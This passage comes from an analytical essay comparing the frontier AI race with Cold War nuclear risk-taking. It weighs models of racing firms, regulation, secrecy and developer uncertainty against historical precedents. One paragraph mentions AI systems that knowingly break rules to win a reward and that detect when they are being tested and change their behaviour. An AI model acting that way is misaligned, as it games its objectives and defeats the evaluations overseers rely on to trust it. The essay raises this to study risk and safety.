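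If the equally dangerous rival has only an even chance of going ahead, the size of the disaster matters again. Raising D/L from 10 to 1,000 cuts the limit from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether holding back would achieve anything. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter AI developers. The pauses of 2026 were short enough to fit that prediction, but OpenAI also shelved a finished model, and at least some of the restraint followed harm that was only local.

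### What has changed since the Cold War

Most AI developers are companies, and a company cannot lose more than it has. If it cares only about profit, a catastrophe may be little worse for it than commercial defeat. In the simple model, if D is only twice L, a company can justify a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe even when its rival is safe and has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about their own profits. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety research. The firms race when the risk is low, slow down when it is high, and might do either in between. Their restraint depends on how likely a disaster is, because they ignore how many people it would kill. They would find it easier to slow down if they cared about any of society's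 losses. Real executives presumably do care, so the model probably overstates how much risk they would tolerate.

Private profit adds to the pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three and serves their joint interests stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4 per cent. The scenario is illustrative, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in the model, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

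AI companies answer to governments, whereas no higher authority could restrain the superpowers. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but is much harder to apply between countries. Regulation could therefore lower the risk that AI developers accept, if governments choose to use it.

AI developers are themselves exposed to a global catastrophe, which should make them more careful than the local cases suggest. But the people who planned for nuclear war were exposed to one too. Personal danger also deters only people who think waiting would make them safer.

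Nuclear deterrence gave each side a reason to wait, because an attacker could expect retaliation. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI offers no such protection because the winner could gain supremacy over the loser. If so, developers and states will accept more risk. Trager reports that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to bring victory. But some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead in AI short-lived, which would reduce the pressure to take risks.

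Rendall and colleagues also think it is unclear whether China is racing to build AI far more capable than people. They cite research that traces much of the story of such a race to American sources, including the technology industry. Companies that spread this story raise other people's estimates of r, and so how much risk those people will accept. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union were certainly building weapons against each other.

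Public debate pushes the other way. The physicists discussed ignition in secret, while AI developers talk openly about extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Public opinion can affect policy, as it did when alarm about fallout helped end most atmospheric nuclear testing.

Openness about what AI systems can do has more mixed effects. Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder for firms to slow down together if each can hide its latest capabilities, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing everyone's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests why these findings differ.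 Rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners when they discover they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

Developers also lack a settled theory for calculating the risk, such as the physicists had for ignition. AI Impacts quotes experts whose estimates range from about 1 per cent to near certainty. Such uncertainty often leads scientists to ask for a halt, as it did in genetics in 1974. But if each developer decides alone, the most optimistic one may decide for everybody. Suppose five developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging a system safe enough. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Without an agreement to stop, uncertainty therefore makes a dangerous launch more likely, even if most developers are cautious.

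### Three predictions and their evidence

People who cite the Cold War may be predicting that pressure will erode AI developers' precautions, that it will do so in a particular way, or that developers will tolerate a particular probability of catastrophe. Each prediction needs its own *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one.

The prediction best supported by the record is that safety work will erode. Bravo's planners avoided evacuating islanders partly to save money, NASA flew on schedule with a quarantine laboratory that had leaked in rehearsal, and the Army resisted an extra safety switch because it might make a warhead less reliable. Deadlines and budgets can weaken safety work whether an accident would be local or catastrophic, so local cases belong in this reference class and the critics' objection about scale has little force here. One version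 of the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the harm to the state that deploys the technology, and the main results still hold. The draft mentions the US military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

The cases don't show how often people drop precautions under pressure, since historians are more likely to study projects that went wrong. That pressure also didn't always come from a rival. The United States tested a bomb at Trinity after Germany had surrendered and kept missiles on high alert after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A truce between AI developers might therefore not end all of their unsafe practices.

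The cases also suggest how precautions will fail. At Bravo, planners added safety margins to a model that left out most of the dangerous cloud. NASA publicly expressed more confidence in the lunar quarantine than it had privately. Officials put off safety improvements to nuclear weapons partly because none had exploded by accident. An auditor at an AI company could look for each of these mistakes.

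This second prediction is less secure than the first because the technology differs. Rendall and colleagues describe AI systems that knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, and others that can tell when researchers are testing them and change their behaviour. No Cold War accident involved a weapon doing anything closely equivalent, so a checklist based only on those accidents would miss some of the most important failures.

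The best precedent for AI may also depend on how a catastrophe would unfold. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than a sudden nuclear attack, because its harms may spread through many connected systems. If so, worldwide fallout, which people could measure and press governments to stop, may be a better precedent than ignition.

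The cases are least useful for predicting how high a probability of catastrophe AI developers will tolerate. Compton's limit was one man's view, and Kennedy's odds were for a war that many people would probably have survived. AI developers may not share either man's attitudes.

AI Impacts collected episodes in which scientists asked whether their work might end the world, and this reference class gives a different answer. Besides the bomb, the gene experiments and the particle collider, it includes a dispute about sending messages into space, which some astronomers feared might attract hostile aliens. In 2007 a committee proposed that an international body should decide whether to send them, but the principle was never adopted. In 2015 Elon Musk and 27 other scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion first, but somebody sent another message in 2017. There was no arms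 race and no large profit to be made, so people may take a disputed risk without either incentive.

In all four episodes, most or all of the work eventually went ahead, but generally because the people doing it thought the danger was small. Nuclear alert is a better precedent for leaders who accept a danger they consider large. AI developers resemble both groups in some ways, but neither group includes private companies whose own leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

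A developer with a clear lead would provide better evidence, because r would be near zero and the developer could not justify taking risks by citing fear of a reckless rival. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay covers roughly this situation. If the company had such a lead, did not delay and published its estimate of the risk, outsiders would have direct evidence, which no Cold War case can provide, of how much risk it tolerates.
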